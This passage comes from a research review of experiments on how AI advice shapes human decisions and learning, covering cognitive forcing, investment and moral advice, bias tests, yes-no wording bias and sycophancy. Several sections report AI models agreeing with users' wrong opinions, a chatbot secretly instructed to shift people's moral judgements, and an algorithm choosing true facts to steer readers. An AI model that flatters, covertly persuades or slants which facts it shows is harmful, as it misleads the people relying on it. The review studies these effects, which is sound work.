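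Other features of the experiments also call for caution. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments can't show how often people would have learned something false or followed a bad reason if it had made mistakes. Gajos and Mamykina tested the three forms of help in separate experiments with different mixes of volunteers and paid workers, although the repeat used only volunteers and still found learning. Green arrows pointed at the reason in the version without a recommendation, but at the answer in the others. The whole study took a median of six minutes, so we don't know whether people remembered the facts a week later.

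People who said they enjoyed hard thinking learned more from reasons alone than people who didn't (0.39 against 0.26, p = 0.02). The two groups did not differ significantly when they got the facts as feedback. Gajos and Mamykina warn that this kind of help may be slower and less pleasant to use, but they don't report times or ratings.

### Making people answer first

An earlier experiment from the same group did measure what people thought of more demanding designs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts a person's quick judgement so that they think more carefully. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended a replacement and explained it, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient.

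Some participants saw the recommendation and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the recommendation. The researchers assigned the designs, and participants made no requests other than that click. The table combines the three forcing designs, as the main analysis does. The last three rows are ratings from 1 to 5.

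| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance (p = 0.003) but did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate help and 67% with forcing. By the break-even formula, forcing would improve decisions only if the AI were right less than about 80% of the time. This AI was right 75% of the time, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people with no AI.

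The forcing designs lowered people's ratings less than the paper's abstract suggests. People found these designs significantly more complex, but their lower ratings for trust and future use could be due to chance. Those who enjoyed hard thinking did trust and like the designs significantly less. Buçinca and colleagues say that this group also benefited more. The difference was clearest for the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement, but both this group and the other participants got significantly better at finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues don't compare how long the designs took, though the 30-second wait alone would add six minutes over twelve meals.

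The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but the experiment was too small to show that answering first works as well as the others, or that it works by itself. Later results are mixed. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people each answer 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, then showed them an AI's answer and let them change their own. The table counts all the answers.

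| First answer | AI's answer | Right after seeing the AI | Wrong after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 109 | 94 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19 | 264 |
| Right | Right | 1,131 | 62 |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | 281 |

People gave up 46% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, and adopted the right answer in only 42% of the cases where the AI could have corrected them. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, while the AI's was 78%. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen it from the start. But committing to an answer first clearly didn't reliably stop people from abandoning it. The trauma clinicians held on to their first answers much more firmly.

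*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This was especially true of people who don't enjoy hard thinking. So the benefit Buçinca and colleagues found depends at least partly on the task and the people doing it.

### Learning from full answers

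The medical trainees in He and colleagues' second experiment learned from an AI that gave its answer, although Gajos and Mamykina's results suggest that an AI should withhold its answer if people are to learn. Some trainees saw the AI's estimate and features for the first 15 scans, then read the remaining 15 without them. They were right on 87.7% of those remaining scans, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI help (p < 0.001). Another group had seen AI output only during a short training session, and that output gave only each nodule's location and its probability of being malignant. This group later got 82.4% right without help (p = 0.015).

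A probability of cancer is close to a bare recommendation, yet these trainees learned from it. They could look at the scan and the AI's estimate together and, over many nodules, start to see what the malignant ones had in common. A nutrition recommendation, by contrast, names the better meal but not the ingredient that made it better, and the next question may depend on a different food. The best-scoring 3% of trainees also won a cash prize, which may have encouraged the others to pay attention. He and colleagues point out that, unlike with an essay or code, nobody can paste a finished answer into this task without looking at the scan. They had no group that saw the features without the probability, so their results don't show whether withholding the probability would have taught the trainees more or less.

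People may learn less when they can get part of the answer whenever they like. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve puzzles by using logical clues to put six objects in order. They did this before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some of them could click for help. Each click revealed the correct position of one object, without giving reasons, and deducted either 0.10 or 0.18 points from the one point for a solved puzzle.

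People with no AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. The gap between no AI and cheap help is only weak evidence of harm (p < 0.10 in a one-sided test). Accuracy afterwards was the same in all three groups, but the cheap-help group took longer, at about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the group with no AI. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, and the number of requests made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for this. But people chose how long to work alone, so the more motivated ones may have learned more for other reasons.

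A longer experiment, on chess training, found a much larger effect. In Poulidis's *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, more than 200 chess club members trained for 12 weeks. Everyone received automatic tips, and some students could also ask the AI to reveal the solution. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school magazine, the students who could ask improved by 30%, and those with only the automatic tips by 64%. Help on request was one of the designs Buçinca and colleagues used to make people think, but they measured mistakes in a single session. A student who asks for the solution whenever a position gets difficult may lose the practice that builds skill. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the chess students knew they were relying on the AI too much but still asked for more help as the weeks went on.

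People can type their own questions and still ask only for the answer. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of people who could message an AI while solving puzzles in the board game Othello, describes one player who opened with "[W]here?!" and then sent "now?" four times. The assistant named a square and added that the move avoided giving White an easy corner. The player got a recommendation with a reason, as in the nutrition experiment, but could make every move without thinking about the reason.

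## Money, personal and moral choices, where no answer key exists

Researchers could mark every answer about meals, lung nodules and logic puzzles as right or wrong, but they can't do that for the borrower's choice of mortgage. In ten years she could work out which loan would have been cheaper, but an unforeseen jump in interest rates would not make the variable rate a bad choice today. Choices such as whether to change jobs or leave a partner are harder still to judge, because people never find out how the other option would have gone.

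Researchers can test for consistency instead of accuracy by giving people two versions of a problem that differ only in something that shouldn't matter, and seeing whether their choices change. A change can reveal a bias even when no one knows the right choice, but someone who chooses the same way both times can still be wrong. Researchers can also check whether a choice fits the person's own goals and reasons, as the trials of patient decision aids did. Or they can ask people later how satisfied they are or how they feel, but the answers depend partly on luck and on everything else in people's lives.

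### Comments on an investor's own plan

Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared an AI that recommends investments with one that comments on the user's own plan. Most of the 21 participants had experience with exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share. Each participant used a simulated trading site with 31 of these funds to invest for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio for about ten years. They built a portfolio without help, then revised it twice as the simulated years passed, once with each AI, in random order.

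The researchers built both AIs on GPT-4o. With *RecommendAI*, participants only pressed a button and read which funds to add or drop. With *ExtendAI*, they first wrote down what they planned to trade and why, and the AI returned their text with comments in bold, for example on funds that overlapped. *ExtendAI* was told to avoid recommending specific funds, though it occasionally mentioned one as an alternative. Participants didn't choose what kind of help to ask for, and they couldn't ask either AI follow-up questions.

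| | Recommends funds | Comments on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the decision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Got new insights from the AI | 67% | 52% |
| Found the AI helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Would use such an AI | 86% | 76% |

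Reicherts and colleagues conclude that the comments led to slightly better decisions, but their evidence is weak. They ran no significance tests, and the number of countries added varied so much between people that a difference of 0.7 means little. Participants spread their money more evenly across countries after the comments, but more evenly across industries after the recommendations. With 21 participants, the ten-point difference in helpfulness amounts to two people.

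The largest difference is that 18 people felt confident after using RecommendAI but only nine were satisfied with the result. The researchers suggest that this could be a form of over-reliance, or that people blamed the AI when their investments did badly. But satisfaction is a poor measure here because participants gave these ratings after seeing how their portfolio had done over two years in a market the researchers had invented, which is weak evidence of whether the portfolio suited someone investing for ten years.

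It is also hard to say which AI influenced people more. RecommendAI had suggested 45% of the trades its users made, while 23% of the trades made with ExtendAI departed from the written plan. The two percentages don't measure the same thing, because someone might have bought a recommended fund anyway.

The interviews are more useful because they show what people gain and lose with each kind of help. Eleven participants preferred the recommendations and ten preferred the comments. Those who liked the recommendations found them quick and easy to act on, and discovered funds they had not considered. One participant who disliked them admitted following them "without thinking too much about it". The comments revealed gaps in some people's plans, but others found them too general, and one didn't know what to do with them.

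The comments also helped people who were still making up their minds more than those who already had a detailed plan. One participant admitted looking for sentences that confirmed their strategy, and another thought such confirmation would make them overconfident. An AI that responds to a person's own reasoning may therefore reinforce that reasoning when it should question it. Most people received recommendations before they had a plan to defend, but some received them too early to think for themselves first.

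### Five problems, with an AI that answers or asks questions

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a far larger experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy. BIT gave adults in the UK and the US a series of short problems and analysed the answers of 3,793 people. One group had no AI. Another could open a chat with Gemini 2.5 Flash below each question. According to the methods section, a third group had to send the AI at least one message before answering, although the summary describes this group as seeing advice by default.

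The fourth group also had to send a message, but the researchers had instructed its AI to ask open-ended questions instead of giving answers, and to focus on "how to think, not what to think". People in all three AI groups wrote their own messages, which makes the experiment closer to ordinary use than most. But the researchers varied access to the AI and its hidden instructions, not what people asked for. The reflective AI also differs from a list of pros and cons because it mainly asked questions and left people to come up with the arguments.

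Each problem had two versions:

- *Decoy.* People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. Half also saw a print-only subscription at the same high price, which is clearly a worse deal.
- *Sunk costs.* People had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when the library offered a better room for free. Half had already paid a non-refundable £300 (or $300), and the others had paid only 30.
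- *Outcome bias.* A taxi driver took the route to the airport that makes 11% of drivers late, instead of one that makes 15% late. The passenger either caught or missed the flight, and people chose a route for the next trip.
- *Anchoring.* People estimated how many babies are born in the US each day after comparing the number with either 100 or 50,000. The correct answer is about 9,900.
- *Trolley problem.* People judged whether it is acceptable to save five people from a train by diverting it towards one person, or by shoving a man off a bridge into its path.

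The table shows how far answers to the two versions differed, based on BIT's regression estimates. Differences are in percentage points, except for anchoring, where they are in births per day. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without AI.

| Problem | No AI | Optional AI | Required AI | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 10 | 18* | 30* | 17 |
| Sunk costs | 29 | 23 | 16* | 24 |
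| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | 10* | 25 |
| Anchoring | 23,600 | 9,600* | 800* | 19,600 |
| Trolley problem | 71 | 66 | 67 | 56* |

Sunk costs, outcome bias and anchoring affected people much less when they had to consult the ordinary AI. These problems do have better and worse answers, and the AI could supply the better one. For instance, it told people that the library was the better choice whatever they had already spent. The reflective AI had no significant effect on any of the three biases.

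Its results look worse still when one considers what people chose. A gap between two versions can shrink because people choose better in one of them or because they choose worse in the other. Adding up the regression estimates gives the approximate share of people who picked the worse option:

| | No AI | Required AI | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the hotel after paying 30 | 23% | 16% | 30% |
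| Kept the hotel after paying 300 | 52% | 32% | 53% |
| Chose the less reliable route after a good trip | 33% | 20% | 41% |
| Chose the less reliable route after a bad trip | 65% | 31% | 66% |

BIT's regression table appears to swap the labels for good and bad trips, so these rows follow BIT's written description of the result. With the reflective AI, the gaps narrowed only because more people chose badly in the version where people usually choose well. Estimates of births show a similar pattern. After the low anchor, the median estimate was about 590 without AI, 300 with the reflective AI and 8,800 with the required ordinary AI.

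On the decoy problem, the ordinary AI made people's choices less consistent. In BIT's trials, it sometimes warned that the expensive subscription was included to make the cheap one look good. When the decoy was present, it correctly explained that the decoy pushes people towards the full package, but then called the full package the most logical choice, so the irrelevant option had changed its advice. By a rough calculation from the standard errors, the decoy shifted choices significantly less with the reflective AI than with the ordinary AI that people were required to use. The reflective AI therefore seems to have spared people some bad advice by withholding the answer.

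The reflective AI had a significant effect only on the trolley problem, the one task without an agreed answer. The gap between approval of diverting the train and approval of shoving the man narrowed, mainly because approval of shoving him rose from about 14% to 27%. BIT suggests that the AI made people consider how similar the two dilemmas are. But the regression seems to compare people by which dilemma they saw first, and if it covers only their first answers, they hadn't yet seen the other dilemma. Some philosophers would welcome the greater consistency, while others would say that using a man's body to stop a train really is different from diverting it. The AI may have changed people's views even though it was instructed not to tell them what to think.

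The results could also reflect differences in who finished the survey. In the required group 70% finished, and in the reflective group 65%, compared with 94% of those without AI, probably because the AI made the survey longer. BIT calculates that under worst-case assumptions some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. Dropout is less likely to bias the comparison between the required and reflective groups, because their dropout rates were similar.

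BIT then removed the AI and gave everyone two new problems, one with a decoy option among gym memberships and one about a non-refundable ticket to a film with terrible reviews. The groups did not differ significantly on either, so neither kind of AI seems to have taught people to avoid the bias on their own. In the nutrition experiment, people who learned from reasons could apply the same fact to the next meal, but here they had to recognise a general mistake in a new setting after a single short chat.

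### Moral advice with and without reasons

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether people judge advice by the reasons for it when a dilemma has no agreed answer. They used the dilemma about pushing a man off a bridge. Participants asked nothing themselves, but read a transcript in which someone else asked whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. The answer advised either for or against it. For half of the participants, the researchers had deleted the reasons and kept only the advice. Some participants knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others believed it came from a moral advisor.

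The table shows how many then thought it right to push the man.

| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a very large difference, but neither the reasons nor the source significantly changed its influence. The analysis covers only the 1,269 people who could correctly identify the advice and its source afterwards. Leaving out those who paid less attention may slightly overstate the influence. Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show how much each recommendation changed what people would have thought without it.

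People found advice more plausible when it came with reasons, but didn't follow it more often. Krügel and colleagues think that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a hard choice and justify it to themselves afterwards. Their evidence is that people who followed the advice rated the same words as more plausible when they came from ChatGPT than when they came from a moral advisor. But people may also have rated the chatbot more generously because they expected less of it.

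If the recommendation influences people more than the arguments do, giving them only the arguments could leave them freer to decide. The experiment didn't test this, because every answer contained a recommendation. Giving a bad reason may also affect people more than giving none. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment by Landes and colleagues found that people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification.

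Conversation with a chatbot can also change moral views for longer than a few minutes. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed four of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Their ratings of four other scenarios, which they discussed with a neutral chatbot, did not change. Participants did not notice that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them, and found the two equally likable and convincing. The study is small, but it suggests that discussing a question with an AI does not in itself protect people from being steered.

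### Does following personal advice help?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied what people do with advice about their own lives. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Participants wrote their own messages, and the researchers varied the model's instructions and whether it had personal information about the user.

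Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice. In the control group, which discussed hobbies and also received advice from GPT-4o, 60% said the same. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it. Giving the model personal information slightly raised the overall share who said they followed its advice, from 74% to 78%.

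Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than people who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, there was no detectable difference. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps those who were ready to make a change were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

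This doesn't show that the advice was bad. A few weeks is too short to judge a career change, and ending a relationship can be right and still make someone miserable for months. Every group had a conversation, and people reported their own behaviour, which they may have misremembered or exaggerated. A safety filter also removed the rare messages it judged harmful, so the results don't describe an unfiltered chatbot.

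The trial's closest test of arguments versus recommendations compared an AI told to give actionable advice with one told to give general advice. The instructions made no reliable difference to whether people followed the advice or how they felt, but they also barely changed what the AI wrote. The two versions differed by only 0.02 on the researchers' measure of how many actionable suggestions a conversation contained, while personal advice and hobby chats differed by 0.52. An AI that laid out the options and recommended nothing would have been a much stronger test.

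### "Should I break up with my boyfriend?"

At least one developer has taken a position without waiting for such a test. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer. The company said new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions was coming soon, but gave no data on whether people who received this kind of help decided better or were happier with their choices.

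It is unclear whether the rule still applies in that form. OpenAI updated its *Model Spec*, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, in October 2025. Its aims include maximising users' autonomy and giving them the information they need to make their own decisions. A model could pursue both aims whether it declined to answer the question about the boyfriend or answered it and explained why. OpenAI had also said, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, that it would not publish a blog post about every update, so it could change its approach without much notice.

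Caution makes sense with a question like this because the AI has heard only one side of the relationship and doesn't know how much the user values, say, companionship over independence. Its answer may also depend on how she worded the question. And if people respond to verdicts on personal questions as they did to the one about the bridge, many would accept the answer whether or not the reasons were good.

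### The case for a plain answer

Sometimes, though, the facts and the person's own goals determine the better choice. BIT's taxi driver wants to get passengers to the airport on time, and one route makes fewer drivers late. Asking him what a successful outcome would look like won't help much if he has drawn the wrong lesson from one bad trip. On this problem, people who had to consult an AI that was free to answer made better choices than people whose AI asked questions.

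Withholding a judgement can also mislead. Suppose the borrower has told the AI that she has no savings and couldn't afford the variable loan's payments if rates rose by two percentage points. If the AI lists four accurate points for each loan without saying that one of them probably outweighs the other seven for her, she might reasonably conclude that the choice is close.

Using a list also takes time and knowledge that not everyone has. The investors spent about twice as long with the AI that commented on their plans, and most of them already knew how to invest. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that an AI be willing to disagree with the user, state its view and its reason, then move on and accept that the decision is the user's. That would give people a clear opinion without insisting on it, although the evidence on moral advice suggests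 that just stating a view may pressure people to adopt it.

The case for plain answers depends on their quality. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular replies on Reddit, though they did not assess what happened to people who took it. Plain financial answers could matter most to people who have nobody else to ask. Blumberg (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, cites a 2025 survey in which more than half of Americans had asked an AI for financial advice, while only about 40% had ever worked with a human adviser. She reports that the advice generally encourages sound habits, such as spending less and saving more for retirement. But prompts written by people who know less about finance get recommendations that lead to less wealth, so the people who most need plain answers may get worse advice.

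## How the wording of the request and the list itself steer the reader

People who describe the same situation to an AI in different words can get different advice. The most direct test of whether the wording of a request affects decisions would randomly assign some people to ask "What should I do?" and others to ask for pros and cons, then compare what they decide. A limited search found no such experiment, though one may exist. Researchers have varied the wording of requests and analysed the models' answers, but mostly without showing those answers to people making a decision. In separate experiments, they have shown people different lists of considerations and recorded how people used them.

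### "No" to both questions

Language models can give contradictory advice depending on how a question is worded. 404 Media, a technology news site, gives the example of someone who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer no when asked whether the person should leave the call to help, and also answer no when asked whether they should stay on the call rather than help.

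*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) documents this habit in four studies (also described in Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the first, 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. On the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also leaned towards "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Both biases reappeared when the researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit, whereas people's answers were much more stable.

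The biases seem to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, since Llama 3.1 showed them strongly after that training but not before it. Maier told Dolan that the team had not examined how users react to the advice. The studies covered moral and social dilemmas, not career advice, but someone with a job offer might get contradictory answers to "Should I leave my job?" and "Should I stay?"

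Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that newer models still contradict themselves, and worked out some of the reasons. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave about 1.35 million answers on 20 moral dilemmas. The basic test uses a pair of questions, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let $p_{\text{yes}}$ be the chance that a model favours an action when it has to answer "yes" to do so, and $p_{\text{no}}$ the chance that it favours the action when it has to answer "no". Then

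$$\text{stance} = p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1, \qquad \text{wording bias} = p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}.$$

Both numbers run from −1 to 1. Suppose a model answers "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Its stance is 0.2, slightly in favour, and its wording bias is −0.6, a strong tendency to answer "no". A user who asked only the first question would usually conclude that the model was against the action, while a user who asked only the second would usually conclude that it was in favour.

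With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came before "no" in the prompt, so it must have answered "no" at least 91% of the time on average, whichever of the two questions it got. Huang's breakdown implies that the bias shrank to −0.49 when "no" came first, so nearly half of the bias depended on the order of the two words. Some of the planned answers for this model were missing, but an effect this large is unlikely to be an accident.

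Asking the question both ways doesn't expose every bias. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias by this measure when it answered without reasoning first. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model tended to choose whichever label meant agreeing with the question (+0.42 on the same scale).

Smaller changes in format can also affect a model's answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question in English raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)".

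### Telling the AI what one thinks

A borrower might write "I think the fixed rate is better for me" before asking for advice. Language models tend to agree with such statements, which researchers call *sycophancy*.

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared AI replies to questions with replies to assertions. The study used 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. Each was rewritten as ten prompts that asserted or denied the claim as a plain statement, a belief or a firm conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to both the questions and the rewritten prompts, and two of these models scored the replies for sycophancy, which included flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to the questions scored close to zero. Replies to the rewritten prompts scored higher by about a quarter of the scale, and the scores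 rose with the user's certainty. "I believe" also produced more sycophancy than "the user believes".

Part of that difference comes from the design of the comparison, because a neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The scores also can't measure how good the advice was, since the questions had no clear answers.

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 openly available models about 42,000 factual questions with clear answers, either alone or with a right or wrong opinion. The models were right about 57% of the time when the prompt contained only the question. Accuracy fell to about 41% when the prompt attributed a wrong answer to an expert, and to 28% when it presented the wrong answer as something "we think".

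The last figure probably exaggerates the problem. That prompt then asked what "we" think the answer is, so a model that repeated the wrong answer had correctly answered the literal question. But every model became less accurate when given wrong opinions and more accurate when given right ones. Tentative opinions had the least influence. The user's own claims to expertise made little difference, which *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also found. Larger models resisted wrong opinions better, but they were no better at correcting their own mistakes.

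People often put a view into their questions without meaning to. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found that users who want a treatment recommendation often ask whether a particular drug will work rather than which drug is best. How often the model then goes along with the user's view seems to depend on the subject. In an Anthropic analysis quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

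These results concern answers and opinions, not lists of pros and cons. A list can be sycophantic without containing anything false, because the model could include better points for the option the user seems to prefer.

### Six true facts about a job offer

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave her job for a new one, and six facts matter to her. The first column of numbers shows how much weight she would give each fact after careful thought. Positive numbers favour the new job. An AI shows her four of the six facts.

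| Fact | Her weight | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new job pays 15% more | +5 | +5 | |
| The work is more interesting | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| She would get five more days of holiday | +1 | | +1 |
| The commute is 40 minutes longer each way | −4 | | −4 |
| The new employer laid people off last year | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| She would leave colleagues she likes | −1 | −1 | |
| Total | +1 | +4 | −3 |

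Together, the six facts slightly favour the new job. List A favours it strongly, while List B favours staying. Neither list looks biased, because each has two true points for the new job and two against it. Counting the points or checking that they are true won't reveal the slant, so she would have to notice which facts are missing.

The number of points can mislead her too. An AI could list the higher pay as three points: a bigger monthly income, larger pension contributions and faster saving for a deposit. These are largely the same advantage, but someone who compares the number of pros and cons will count it three times.

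The order of the points matters if the reader reads the first ones more carefully or compares later ones with them. If the reader stops halfway, the order also determines which facts they see. Wording can change how much weight the reader gives each fact. For example, a commute that is 40 minutes longer each way adds 300 hours over 225 working days, so an AI could truthfully describe it as "somewhat longer" or as "300 more hours of travel a year".

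### Four experts and a list of topics

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that a ready-made list can influence people who know a subject well. Four policy experts identified the main topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked alone, and two saw GPT-4's list of 22 topics and its topic labels on the paragraphs. The experts did not write requests to the model.

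The two unaided experts found 14 and 21 topics, which they merged into a list of 27. The two with the model's list found 14 and 12 topics, which they merged into a list of 12. They mostly grouped or removed the model's suggestions and added few topics of their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which were not in the model's list in any form. One of these was policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended even though it took up little of the interviews.

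A longer list isn't necessarily better, and with only two experts on each side, differences between them could explain part of the gap. The next stage was a fairer comparison, in which each expert used the agreed list of 20 topics to label the paragraphs of one new interview with the model's suggestions and another without them.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, corrected for chance | 43.9% | 71.5% |
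| Share of the model's labels that the expert also used | 44.0% | 71.4% |
| Reading and labelling speed (words per minute) | 96 | 225 |

When the experts were shown suggestions, agreement was higher for every expert and every interview. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts anchored on the model's output. Their significance test overstates the certainty of this result because it assumes that paragraphs labelled by the same person are independent. The interviews also had no independently correct labels, so closer agreement may partly have been an improvement, if some suggestions reminded the experts of topics they would have missed. But if the unaided labels are a reasonable guide, more than half of the model's suggestions were ones the experts would not have chosen themselves.

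The 2025 study *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* also reports anchoring among crowdworkers who saw a model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task. It suggests testing whether specialists are less susceptible. The four policy experts give some reason to doubt that expertise alone prevents anchoring.

### Choosing which reasons to show

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested selection more directly in *From Text to Trust*. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Everyone with AI help saw a recommendation from a statistical model, which was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. The researchers also had GPT-4 write a short analysis of how each fact in the profile might have influenced the recommendation. They varied which analyses participants saw, and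 participants typed no requests.

In the first experiment, with 284 people, some saw only the recommendation, some saw all the analyses at once, and others saw them one at a time in random order. The analyses made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

For the second experiment, Li and colleagues built an algorithm to choose the analyses. It predicted what a participant would decide alone and combined this with the statistical model's recommendation to estimate the best answer, which became the target. It then used the earlier participants' decisions to predict how each analysis would affect a reader. Its basic measure of an analysis was

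$$\ln \frac{P(\text{reader chooses the target after reading it})}{P(\text{reader chooses the target before reading it})}.$$

An analysis that raises the chance from 50% to 60% scores $\ln 1.2 \approx 0.18$. The score measures only how far an analysis moves the reader towards the target, not whether it is accurate or important. The algorithm also accounted for analyses it could show later, and stopped when it expected no further gain.

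| | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses read per profile, in random order | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Analyses read per profile, chosen by the algorithm | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Chosen analyses that supported the recommendation, when it matched the target | 64% | 69% |
| Chosen analyses that supported the recommendation, when it did not match the target | 11% | 15% |

Among the experiment's 844 participants, those who saw the selected analyses were significantly more accurate on both tasks than those who saw analyses in random order or in order of importance. They also over-relied less than any other group that saw a recommendation, while under-reliance did not differ significantly. However, Li and colleagues report a significant accuracy gain over the recommendation alone only on the income task, not on the reoffending task.

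People might have done better just because they had less to read. Li and colleagues tested this in another experiment, where all groups saw about the same number of analyses. Analyses chosen by the algorithm still led to significantly higher accuracy than randomly chosen ones on both tasks (p = 0.044 for income and p < 0.001 for reoffending).

Participants could see the whole profile from the start, so the algorithm only changed which facts they read a comment about. To increase reliance on a prediction of high income, it most often showed comments about a professional occupation, being male and working in the private sector. To reduce reliance, it most often showed comments about youth, divorce and limited education. The job lists could have a stronger effect, because readers can't weigh missing facts they don't know about.

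Li and colleagues warn that someone could give the same algorithm a harmful target, such as making judges harsher towards a particular group. They did not test this, and the target they used was fairly good, but the method has no safeguard against a bad one.

### Order, number and strength of wording

Evidence for the other three routes is less direct. In Li and colleagues' study, the group that read analyses in order of importance also read different analyses from the algorithm's group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Xu and colleagues had the impression that people favoured the first of two suggested answers, but they based this on a handful of questions. In Huang's tests, the order of the printed options changed the models' answers, but the tests don't show whether order affects human readers.

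The effect of the number of points is also uncertain. In Li's first experiment, seeing seven or eight analyses at once did not detectably change people's decisions, so a longer list doesn't automatically have more influence. But those analyses could point in different directions. A list with five points for one option and two for the other would better test whether people count the points on each side.

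Strong wording in a list of pros and cons could plausibly draw more attention to a point or make readers rely on it more. The closest evidence comes from two experiments, neither of which varied the wording of individual points. In one, people relied on trivia answers far more often after "I'm pretty confident" than after "I'm pretty sure". In the other, a red mark made pilots pay attention to a wet runway they knew was harmless.

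### Models with a deliberate slant

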